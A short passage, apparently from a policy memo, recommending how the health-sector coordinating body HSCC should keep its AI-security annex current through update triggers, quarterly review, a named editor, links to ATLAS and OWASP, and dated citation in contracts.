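HSCC should also name the events that would make it reconsider the annex. These could include a new OWASP edition, a relevant ATLAS technique becoming "realized", or a Health-ISAC alert that more than one hospital has confirmed. HSCC could check for these every quarter and publish an update only when something has changed.

Staffing is the main practical difficulty, because HSCC relies on volunteers and two of its AI workstreams are already late. One named editor with authority to publish corrections would help more than another committee. HSCC could also link to ATLAS and OWASP instead of copying their lists, so that it has less text to maintain. Contracts should cite the annex by date so that the vendor and the hospital follow the same version.
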